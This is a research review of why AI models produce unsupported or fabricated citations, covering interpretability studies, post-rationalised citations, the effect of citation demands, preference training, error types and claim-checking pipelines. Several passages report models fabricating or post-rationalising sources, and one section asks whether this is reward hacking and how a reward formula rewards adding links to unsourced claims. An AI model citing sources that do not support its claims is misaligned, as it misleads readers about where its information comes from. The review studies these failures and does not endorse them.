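The activation at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive for the citation, though it should matter a great deal if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide to cite by a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. The evidence is suggestive but not firm, because some effects did cluster at the last words of the answer, and they did not trace how the model arrives at the answer.

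The experiment also does not test a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, which is the most important case for silent sources. A distractor about Peru lacks both the country in the question and the answer. If the model relies on the repeated name, it should often cite the Uganda document too.

### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss then changed the strength of the components they had found. Multiplying the output of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the output of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations (69%), but slightly reduced the number of correct answers. Because there were only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the removal rate is wide, from about 42% to 87%.

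Across the full set of questions, stronger components produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, while weaker components produced fewer of both. The components therefore seem to affect how many citations the model produces more than they test whether each one is justified.

The same adjustment helped on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, but the results stayed very poor. The share of responses citing exactly the required documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. With a slightly stronger adjustment, the number with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the count missed citations written as "from Document 1" instead of with a marker.

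These findings all come from one small model. The patching used only questions that were built on a single template and gave clearly opposite results in the two runs. The measure also cannot distinguish a component that promotes the bracket from one that only suppresses the full stop, since both raise the score. Larger models, which have had more training in citing, may work differently.

### Citing a page for the words in it

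Wallat and colleagues tested a much larger model, the 104-billion-parameter Command-R+, without examining its internals. Cohere trained this model specifically to answer from documents. It answered 1,444 real search questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. Its answers averaged about five citations, and the cited phrases had a median length of four tokens.

The researchers took a cited phrase from an answer, added it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. For "Who played Apollo Creed in the movie Rocky?", they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, in the middle of a quotation from Nixon. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as one of its sources.

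They used three kinds of document. The table counts only the cases where the same phrase appeared in the new answer, 63–70% of the total.

| Document with the phrase added | Phrase appeared again | Model cited the document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage, from a search for another question | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
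| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues treat these citations as signs of post-rationalisation, but their experiment is stronger evidence that the model matches words than that it answered from memory. In the Apollo Creed case, two genuine sources were still in the input, so the model could have taken the answer from them and added a citation to the Nixon passage because it contained the same name.

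The 12% is the clearest result because a random passage has almost no chance of supporting the claim. The higher figures are harder to interpret because a passage about the cast of *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" comes closer to saying that he was in the film, and some readers might accept it as weak support.

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered documents contained the claim by giving the model only the altered document. It produced the original phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had one or all of the documents it had first cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably did not contain the claim. But the researchers had expected a rate near zero for the altered documents and a much higher one for the originals, so the check is less reassuring than they had hoped.

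The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited in the worst of three conditions. The experiment does not estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. But the paper's abstract describes the figure as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* repeats it as a share of citations in the output of retrieval systems.

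### Is memory the culprit?

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) complicates the theory that unsupported citations appear when a model's memory overrides the page. Two Llama models wrote long reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. It found no support for 93 of 301 citations from the 3-billion-parameter model (31%) and 107 of 572 from the 8-billion-parameter model (19%).

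The researchers then measured how strongly the feed-forward layers changed the activation at the citation digit. Earlier research suggests that these layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge, so the memory theory predicts larger changes at unsupported citations. In both models, the changes were larger at supported citations. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory helps when it agrees with the page, and that errors come from poor coordination between recalling and reading.

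These signals are weak. The best detector built from them ranked a random unsupported citation as more suspicious than a random supported one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals are also correlations, unlike the patching results. Still, they are some evidence that not every unsupported citation comes from the model ignoring its documents.

### Pages on the right subject without the detail

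A search for Harrow Bridge finds a page about the bridge, but that page may not name its engineer. If the model names the engineer anyway, the page is the closest thing it has to a source.

Of the remaining explanations, this one has the best evidence. Llama's reliance on a repeated name would produce this error, and Command-R+ cited altered documents four to five times as often when they were on topic. The explanation also fits the audits, in which cited pages are usually about the right subject and the most common failure is that the page never mentions the claim.

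The evidence is still indirect, because Wallat and colleagues added the missing words to the page, whereas the real Harrow page does not contain "Dana Cole". In that case, only the bridge's name could have prompted the citation. A direct test would delete the supporting sentence from a page and check whether the model still makes the claim and cites the page. If it does, it is relying on the page's subject rather than on the statement.

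### Instructions that demand a citation

Telling a model to cite every sentence seems likely to produce bad citations, because the model must add a citation even when a sentence has no source. However, most of the evidence concerns invalid or fabricated references rather than real pages that don't support the claim.

For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, then looked up the references in scholarly databases. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written from looser prompts more often made unsupported claims about concepts. Demanding citations may therefore change the kind of error as well as the amount, although the sample is small.

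In a larger test, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026), four models wrote paragraphs with reference lists on 144 research questions, using five prompts and no search tool. Software checked the 17,443 references against two databases. The table shows the share the software could match to a real publication.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
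|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Five, all from a set range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Eight, in the style of a literature survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Five, without claiming access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Eight, with all three constraints | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The limit on years did the most damage. The models nearly always gave dates inside the range, but far fewer of the references existed. All the ranges ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, so the models had to cite recent papers, which they had the least information about. The survey prompt, by contrast, improved Claude Sonnet's results. A demanding instruction seems to do the most harm when the model has little real material to draw on.

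The software left the remaining 36–61% of references in each cell of the table unresolved. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real. They did not check whether the real papers supported the claims. Every prompt also asked for a fixed number of references, so the study cannot show what happens when nobody asks for references.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares how often models fabricate citations when a prompt asks for citations and when it does not. Twelve versions of open models answered 900 questions about court cases and scientific and medical literature without using search. A third of the questions had no correct source. Among models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, an estimated 34% of answers to a neutral prompt contained a fabricated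 citation. This rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. It rose only to 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length does not explain most of the increase.

Naboulsi also tried telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The share of answers with any citation fell from 68% under the neutral prompt to 32%.

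The study is strong evidence that demanding citations causes these models to fabricate them, but it provides almost no evidence about unsupported citations. It had a category for real works cited for the wrong claim but recorded none, and its software generally accepted a reference once it found the work in a database. A model with search could respond to the same demand by citing the most closely related page it found. That is a reasonable extension of the result, but none of the three studies tested it.

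### Training that rewards the look of good sourcing

Developers often train a model on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers and picks the better one. If the judges prefer answers with citations but do not open the links, an irrelevant link helps an answer as much as a good one, and the model may learn to add links regardless of what the pages contain.

People who judge AI answers may reward citations even when the cited pages are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers from AI search tools. Answers with more citations tended to win. In about 800 of the conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. In a statistical model of the votes, the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with winning to almost the same degree,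 with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. The number of contradicting citations had no clear effect. These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

Experts were harder to impress with citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 votes by researchers who could open the sources. Each standard deviation increase in the number of citations reduced an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while greater variety among the cited sources raised it by 1.8 points. A smaller set of 169 expert comparisons showed the same pattern. Whether training rewards adding more links therefore depends on who judges the answers.

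Models increasingly judge answers. Hou and colleagues had four models compare pairs of answers without access to the sources, after damaging the reference list of one answer in each pair. Scrambled titles and wrong years made the judges less likely to prefer the damaged answer, by about 6 to 20 points. A judge that cannot open a link has little chance of noticing that it leads to the wrong page, and swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles reduced the preference by only 2 to 4 points. That effect was statistically clear for just two of the judges.

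It is much less certain that these preferences *cause* bad citations. Naboulsi compared models at successive stages of training. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at the end. Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the starting level after that stage and 17 times after preference training, and the final stage did not raise them further. The starting level is also artificially low because the models rarely cited anything before post-training. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", since simply following instructions could produce the same results.

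Some developers now reward support directly, but even then the details matter. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, uses a language model to score each claim on recall (whether the cited text supports it) and precision (whether the cited text is relevant to it). An uncited factual claim scores 0 for recall and 1 for precision. The harmonic mean of the two is

2 × 0 × 1 / (0 + 1) = 0

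An agent that has written an unsourced claim therefore loses nothing under this part of the score by adding a link, and it gains if the judge is lenient. To do better reliably, it has to find real support or leave the claim out. This follows from the formula, but agents may or may not learn to exploit it.

The citation reward may not have much influence either way. *DR Tulu* (2025), from which *DEEPRUBRIC* adapted its reward, turned off the citation reward for the second half of one training run. The average score on four benchmarks was 61.2 without it and 60.6 with it. But those averages measure the overall quality of the reports, so citation accuracy could have changed without showing up in them.

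### Blended sources and lost hedges

A model writing a report from 15 pages has many chances to cite the wrong page for a correct fact. Dassen and colleagues give the example of a report that correctly states a standard dose of 100 mg, found in one document, but cites another document that says 10 mg. They use the term "attribution drift" for the idea that a model loses track of its sources as a report gets longer.

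There is little evidence for drift. Dassen and colleagues did not report whether errors became more common towards the end of a report. Their smaller model had a higher error rate than the larger one even though its reports were shorter (about 780 tokens against 1,090), but it was also the weaker model. Two research agents in another experiment cited less accurately as they searched more, which fits drift, but the experiment could not separate drift from the effect of longer reports. Separating them would require reports of equal length written from different numbers of documents.

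Compression is another plausible cause, though there is little evidence for it. If a page says "the county expects the bridge to reopen in March", a summary may say "the bridge reopened in March". The summary drops "expects", which made the original true, but keeps the bridge, the month and every other term that could lead a model to cite the page. The AI Overview that wrongly described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon may have made a similar error by shortening a description of a loop around the Moon.

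Miroyan and colleagues looked through the irrelevant citations in their data and found some claims that differed subtly from the source, along with invented connections and pages only loosely related to the claim. They did not count these cases or single out claims that had lost a hedge, such as "expects" or "may". Researchers could measure how often models drop hedges by giving a model pages full of such words and counting how many of its cited sentences keep them.

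## Why are names and dates the typical unsupported details?

Examples of unsupported citations usually involve a name or a date, as the bridge example does. Researchers have not shown that names and dates are the most frequent unsupported details. Errors in dates and numbers are the easiest to define and among the easiest to check, which helps explain why people notice them and researchers count them. Claims that overstate what a source found may be at least as common.

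The large citation audits don't show whether names and dates are the typical unsupported details, because they classify failures by how the cited page relates to the claim. Xu and colleagues recorded whether the pages omitted or contradicted a claim, but not whether the problem was in a name, a number or a cause. Pooling smaller studies doesn't help either. *LAAF* (2026), a review of hallucination research, found that the studies differ too much in their definitions, prompts and subject areas to give a combined frequency for any type of error.

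A count of errors also depends on how many names and dates a text contains. Suppose a report has 100 names and dates, 6 of them unsupported, and 10 statements about causes, 4 of them unsupported. Names and dates make up 60% of the errors, but a statement about a cause is almost seven times as likely to be unsupported (40% against 6%). Most published breakdowns give only shares of the errors, so they can't show which kind of statement is most likely to be unsupported.

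### Early research on summaries

The association between unsupported details and names goes back to research on automatic summaries. Much of this research used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest is the model's input. Journalists often put a full name, an age or a place in the opening sentence and don't repeat it. A model trained on XSum therefore learns to add such details whether or not its input contains them.

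Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked people to mark hallucinated text in XSum summaries. More than 70% of the summaries contained some, and most of it was added material rather than a distortion of something in the article. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, focused on named entities, such as people, places and organisations. Unsupported names are easy to count because software can search the article for them, but this measure finds only errors involving entities. Nan and colleagues also reduced the problem by removing training examples whose summaries contained names missing from the article.

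Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) used a broader scheme in the FRANK benchmark. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) lists the scheme's seven error types. The examples below are invented and refer to the page that reads, "Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs, paid for by the county."

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
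| Predicate | The action or state | "Harrow Bridge closed after 14 months of repairs" |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | "The railway company paid for the repairs" |
| Circumstance | The time, place or similar | "Harrow Bridge reopened after 4 months of repairs" |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "The county paid for the repairs, and it reopened after 14 months" |
| Discourse link | How statements are connected | "Harrow Bridge reopened, and 14 months of repairs followed" |
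| Out of article | The source lacks the information | "Harrow Bridge reopened in March 2024" |
| Grammar | The sentence makes no sense | "Harrow Bridge county the repaired paid" |

A wrong date is a circumstance error if the article gives a different date and an out-of-article error if it gives none. Likewise, a wrong name is an entity error if the article gives a different name and an out-of-article error if it gives none. The out-of-article row also includes invented causes and anything else the article lacks, so we can't calculate the share of errors that involve names and dates from these rows.

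The table has no separate row for overstatement. *InFi-Check* (2026) uses a similar scheme to construct faulty claims, and one of its predicate errors changes a forecast that 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion at the box office into a statement that it "reached" that sum. The totals therefore don't distinguish a dropped hedge like this from a wrong verb.

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) studied chatbot answers to open questions and argued that hallucinations take many forms besides wrong entities, including wrong relations, invented things and unverifiable statements.

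The early summaries are also a poor guide to current ones. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines several collections of model output in which people had marked the unsupported words. In the collection adapted from the summaries of Maynez and colleagues, they had marked an average of 46.6% of the words in each summary. The average was 15.4% in one collection of summaries by more recent models and 3.0% in another. Part of the gap comes from different rules for marking, but Huang and Lane warn that the older systems also made different kinds of errors from modern models.

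### Breakdowns from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still lack a clean count of how many unsupported details are names and dates. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) comes closest to supporting the usual view that most are. It sorted the errors in an Arabic model's answers and found that 58.9% were factual contradictions, meaning incorrect factual values, 27.4% were inconsistent with the context, and 11.1% were fabrications. But factual contradictions are not limited to names and dates, and all the answers came from one 9-billion-parameter model.

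Search agents show a different pattern. In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) had 16 models carry out 100 long search tasks and two other models check each round of searching for problems. The checkers flagged 6,503 rounds with a problem that fit one of ten error types. Three types accounted for 78.9% of these flags: breaking a condition of the task (2,124), insufficient evidence (1,782) and leaving out required information (1,222).

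This result is weaker than it looks. The largest category, broken task conditions, may include many date errors. For example, an agent that returns an event from 2025 when asked for one from 2026 has broken a condition by getting a date wrong. The flags also mark rounds whose content related to a problem, not places where the agent made a mistake. A separate audit looked for actual mistaken commitments in a sample of rounds and found none, whereas the original procedure had produced 349 flags.

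The type of question seems to matter too. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 answers from real conversations, 251 of which contained a hallucination. Tasks that required numerical reasoning or an understanding of time were the most prone to hallucination. This is some evidence that models struggle with dates, but a question about time can also produce errors unrelated to dates.

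### Easy to define and easier to check

Names and dates suit automatic detection because they occupy a few identifiable words. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a detector for fabricated names, dates and citations rather than false claims, because a program can label the exact tokens involved. An exaggerated conclusion may contain no wrong word, as when a study of 40 children is described only as "a study of children".

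Some errors also take longer to check for than others. A reader can compare two years or two percentages in seconds. *How Are Citations Wrong?* includes a human-written example in which a paper reports that 32% of patients were lost to follow-up, while the passage it cites gives an average of 23%. *DeepFact* (2026) found that a single difficult claim in a deep research report could take hours to check, because the evidence was spread over several technical sources. Readers with limited time will therefore find more wrong years than errors in claims that combine several sources.

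Models have more trouble checking names than numbers. In the error-naming test by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, F1 scores were 0.73–0.87 for wrong numbers but only 0.39–0.55 for wrong entities, not much better than the 0.28–0.53 for over-generalisation. The models' reasoning showed that they tended to correct a wrong entity silently before judging the citation. The shares of each error type in this dataset are weak evidence of how often the errors occur naturally, because annotators created most of them to fit the categories.

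In Huang and Lane's study, GPT-5-mini found at least part of 74.9% of the unsupported passages that people had marked. Another model sorted the 2,524 passages that GPT-5-mini missed and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. Among the rest, overgeneralisations were the largest group at about 40%, and unsupported details made up about 31%. Huang and Lane did not sort the passages that GPT-5-mini caught, so overgeneralisations could be harder to catch or just more common.

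Some verifiers also flag details that the source does support. *Peerify* (2026) tested verifiers on claims from scientific manuscripts, all of them supported by the manuscripts. In 55.3% of the 150 wrong verdicts that were reviewed, the verifier had downgraded the claim to "partially supported" over one detail that the evidence did not repeat word for word, such as an exact count or a numeric threshold. An audit with such a verifier would overstate the share of errors involving specific details.

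### Overstated conclusions

Several studies suggest that overstatement may be as typical a problem as unsupported names and dates. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals. In a comparison of 100 medical articles, summaries from three models were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations than summaries by experts. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, although the Claude models stayed close to the texts. The study did not count wrong names and dates, so it doesn't show which problem is more common.

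Models can also exaggerate how relevant a source is while getting every name and date right. In an experiment in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems received papers related to a research question and described how closely each paper matched it. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match.

People make the same kind of error. In one case that Liu, Zhou and colleagues collected, researchers had counted how many focus groups published studies used, without recommending a number, but a later article cited their paper as recommending one. The researchers later checked 205 articles that referred to their work and found that 50.7% presented its description of common practice as advice. That is a very high rate for a single error, though they presumably checked because they had already noticed the problem.

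### How a specific detail goes wrong

Unsupported names and dates are probably frequent, even if they are not the most common errors, partly because the way a model writes can make a specific detail hard to avoid. After "Harrow Bridge reopened in", nearly every fluent continuation is a month, a season or a year, whether or not the cited page gives one. The model could have avoided a date by writing "reopened after long repairs" instead. Similarly, "led by" calls for a name.

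A model can often produce a likely name or date from its training. The Google overview about Coachella tickets named AXS, although its cited pages mentioned only other sellers, such as StubHub. AXS belongs to AEG, whose subsidiary Goldenvoice runs Coachella, so AXS and Coachella probably appear together in a good deal of training text. The claim could therefore plausibly have come from training, and it may well be true.

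A model can also make up a plausible value entirely. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper that he and Kirsten Jack had published in 2018. The paper describes workshops in which community groups in Manchester and Bristol wrote poems about environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not examine memory and contained no such figure. The summary also dated the paper to 2019.

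A sentence that begins "poetry boosts memory by" almost requires a percentage, which may explain the 27%, but not why the model wrote about memory at all. Illingworth doesn't say whether Claude had the full text or only the title, so the cause could be a misreading or a guess. He caught the error because he wrote the paper, and he notes that an exact figure makes a sentence seem checked. He adds that the model was the best of its time and that he now sees overclaiming instead, such as a correlation reported as a cause. This is one person's experience, but it fits the studies of overstatement.

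#### Dates that depend on other dates

Many pages leave out the year or use a relative date. Suppose a page published on Sunday 3 March 2024 states that Harrow Bridge "reopened last Tuesday". The bridge reopened on 27 February, but a model that takes the month from the publication date will write "March". If the site updates the page in June and shows only the new date, the model may write "June". The dates of the event, the first publication and the update are all plausible answers to when the bridge reopened.

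Relative dates can mislead an audit as well. Xu and colleagues used software that removed headers and footers from each page. If the publication date was in a header, their verifier may not have received it, even though a reader could have used it to work out the date of the event. It is unknown how often this happened.

One of the audit's examples shows how two careful sources can give different years. An overview described *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director. The cited *Hollywood Reporter* page dated the film to 2023, and the cited Netflix page dated it to 2024. The film opened in a few cinemas on 29 December 2023 and reached Netflix on 5 January 2024. The audit counted the claim as unsupported because the cited pages disagreed, but a reader who followed the Netflix link would have found 2024 there.

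Annual events are another source of unsupported details, because last year's page matches almost every word of a question about this year's event. The overview that listed 10:30 p.m. as the end time of the 2026 Oscars may have taken that time from 2025, or it may have added the usual three and a half hours to the 7 p.m. start. Xu and colleagues counted the claim as supported, so their rate of unsupported claims leaves out any details taken from earlier years that they treated the same way.

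#### The right value in the wrong place

A detail can be copied perfectly and still be wrong because it belongs to something else. *NumTrace* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about company filings. It separates a number's value from its "binding", meaning the entity, concept, period, unit and scope it applies to. In one answer, a GPT model reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares. That figure was in the cited filing, but it was for only one member of the group. The group's holding across three filers was 2,854,645 shares.

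Searching the page for "256" would have seemed to confirm the claim. The same thing can happen when a model merges two people or organisations with similar names, because each detail is real but attributed to the wrong one.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) audited numbers in papers written by AI research agents and found 53 that were unsupported. Of these, 47 were real values from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six did not appear in the available files. The samples did not represent all claims equally, and adjusting for this reduced the share of misplaced values from 89% to 81%. The agents were reporting their own experiments, which produce many similar numbers, so the share may be lower for summaries of web pages. Still, the result suggests that at least some apparently invented details come from the model's input.

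An unsupported name or date could still get a citation if other models behave like the small model Van Dort and Heuss studied, which cited a document largely because it shared a name with the question. A page about Harrow Bridge could then trigger a citation for any claim about the bridge, including one with the wrong year. This is an inference, because their experiment did not test claims that named the right entity but gave the wrong date.

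### Errors in answers that cited the BBC

People often cite a BBC study published in February 2025 for the idea that chatbots get dates and numbers wrong. In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. The BBC normally blocks these companies from its site but lifted the block for the test. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic then reviewed the answers.

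Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that reviewers found factual errors, including incorrect statements, numbers and dates, introduced in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content. Owen (2025) omits the restriction to answers citing BBC content, which makes the finding seem broader than it was. The study also found that 13% of the quotations taken from BBC articles were altered or missing from the cited article, a figure based on only eight faulty quotations.

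The 19% figure does not show how many of the errors were dates or numbers, but Tobitt (2025) describes several of each in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*. Copilot gave the wrong year for the singer Liam Payne's death and misstated the number of prisoners released early in the UK by a factor of three. Perplexity gave the wrong date for the broadcaster Michael Mosley's death.

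Other errors involved no name or date. Gemini reported that the NHS advises against vaping as a way to quit smoking, when the NHS recommends it. ChatGPT and Perplexity overgeneralised a rise in the energy price cap by applying it to the whole UK, although the BBC articles they cited made clear that it did not cover Northern Ireland.

Old pages caused some of the errors. When asked for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, Copilot relied entirely on a BBC live page from 2022. A claim could be fully supported by that page and still be out of date.

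The people who conducted the study worked for the publisher whose content they were judging, and the assistants have changed since December 2024. The European Broadcasting Union's larger follow-up in 2025 found major accuracy problems, including invented and outdated information, in a fifth of answers, but it does not give a separate rate for dates either.

### Added details that are true

An unsupported detail can still be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly says Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797". The reference text did not contain the date, but Austen did finish an early version of the novel, called *First Impressions*, in 1797.

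Early estimates of how often added details are true vary widely. Maynez and colleagues judged more than 90% of the added material in their summaries to be wrong. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) also studied XSum summaries but looked only at names and other entities. They found that about half of the entities that did not appear in the source article were correct.

Cao and colleagues studied summaries from BART, which had learned from far more text than most of the models in the earlier study, so its guesses were probably better. They also judged single names rather than longer passages, and a single name is more likely to be correct. Both studies used one-sentence summaries from models that are now very old, so neither figure is a reliable guide to current chatbots.

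Newer models store more facts, so a larger share of the details they add may be true, especially about well-known subjects. The share is probably lower for obscure people and recent events, about which a model has stored less. Readers can't tell true additions from false ones by checking the linked page, because it confirms neither. Whether a detail is true matters when someone tries to repair the citation, because only a true detail can have a reliable source to cite instead.

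Researchers could use the audit of AI Overviews to get a current estimate. They could take a random sample of the claims that the audit's collected pages did not address, check them against other sources to see how many were true, and count how many depended on a name or a date.

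## How is a single claim checked against its source?

A person can check a cited claim by opening the link and looking for the passage that backs it. Automated checkers do much the same thing in a fixed order:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Pair the claim with the page its citation points to.
4. Fetch the full page and keep a dated copy.
5. Find the passage that comes closest to stating the claim.
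6. Give a verdict: supported, partly supported, silent, contradicted or page unavailable.
7. Keep the claim, correct it, re-attribute it, flag it or delete it.

Published systems merge or skip some of these steps. For example, the medical pipeline in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* ends with the verdict.

### The bridge sentence, step by step

A checker splits the sentence "Harrow Bridge reopened in March 2024 after 14 months of repairs led by Dana Cole [1]" into four claims. The checker then replaces phrases such as "the reopening" and "the repairs" with full descriptions, and pairs all four claims with the page cited as [1]. The checker downloads that page and saves it with the date. Only one sentence on the page is relevant: "Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs, paid for by the county."

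| Claim | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Bridge reopened. | Supported | Keep |
| Harrow Bridge reopened in March 2024. | Silent | Look for another source |
| Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs. | Supported | Keep |
| Dana Cole led the repairs to Harrow Bridge. | Silent | Look for another source |

If the search for other sources finds nothing, the checker deletes both details:

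"Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs [1]."

If it finds a county notice that gives the date but doesn't mention Cole, it can keep the date and cite the notice:

"Harrow Bridge reopened in March 2024 [2] after 14 months of repairs [1]."

Each citation marker now follows the words its page supports. Cole may have led the repairs, in which case the checker has deleted a true claim.

### Claims lost in splitting

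Claims that the splitter misses go unchecked. When Xu and colleagues reviewed their splitter's output for 100 AI Overviews, none of the claims it extracted went beyond the overview's text, but it had missed at least one fact in 62 of the overviews.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared four methods for splitting text into claims, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They divided the sentences into small pieces of information, marked each piece as verifiable or not, and checked whether the extracted claims included it.

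| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable information captured | Unverifiable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify and designed the test, so Claimify's good results need independent confirmation. The differences among the other three are still informative. VeriScore extracted claims conservatively and missed 44% of the verifiable information. DnD captured the most, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text, so a checker using it would sometimes fault an answer for claims it does not contain.

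It is also unclear how finely to split a sentence. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks and repairs citations to individual pages of scanned documents. Splitting the system's claims into smaller facts and requiring every fact to pass lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, because each extra judgement was another chance to reject a good claim.

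Splitting does help with longer passages. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their commercial checker on news summaries, treating each summary of several sentences as one item. The checker was right about 15 summaries that a single model had misjudged, in eight cases because it read the summary one sentence at a time and isolated a wrong detail. Together, the two results suggest splitting a passage into claims of about one assertion each and no further, although they come from very different documents.

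### Wrong pronouns and dropped qualifiers

Suppose an answer reads, "Dana Cole replaced Ruth Amin as county engineer. She led the bridge repairs." If the rewriter replaces "she" with "Amin", the checker will search a page about Cole for the wrong name and report an error that isn't in the answer.

Rewriting can also hide an error. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes how a splitter could change a statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty so that it gives his date of birth as December 18, 1949. If the source gives that date, the claim passes, even though the original statement was different.

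Claimify asks a language model whether readers would agree on what an ambiguous sentence means. If they probably wouldn't, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it. This prevents some false verdicts, but it leaves the sentence unchecked unless a person looks at it. Claimify also puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reviewer can see what it added.

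Dropping a qualifier usually makes a claim easier to support. If an answer says that all lanes of Harrow Bridge reopened and the splitter returns "Harrow Bridge reopened", the page supports the shorter claim and the check misses the overstatement.

Losing context can also lead a checker to the wrong source. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a splitter shortens a sentence describing Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect". A checker searching the web might then wrongly confirm the claim with a page about a building architect named John Miller. This mistake is less likely when the checker reads only the cited page than when it searches for a replacement source.

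To estimate how much context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson restored the missing context to each claim and searched the web again. The verdict changed for 11.5–13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. Some verdicts may have changed only because the second search returned different pages.

### Which page, and which copy of it?

A link at the end of a paragraph may apply to the whole paragraph or only to its last sentence. Some models put a footnote after each statement and others listed their links at the end, so *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* tested every statement against every source in the answer. This avoids the ambiguity but, like the audit of AI Overviews, does not detect links placed beside the wrong sentence.

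A checker can catch misplaced links by comparing the claim with the linked page first and then with the answer's other sources. If the linked page doesn't support the claim but another source does, the checker can move the link to that source.

Fetching a page can fail without an error message. A login form or cookie notice may load normally and contain plenty of text, none of it from the article. Xu and colleagues met paywalls on 262 pages and kept whatever was visible, usually the headline and opening paragraphs. A claim from further down would then look unsupported. "Page unavailable" is a better verdict here than "silent", because the checker has not seen the part of the page that could contain the claim.

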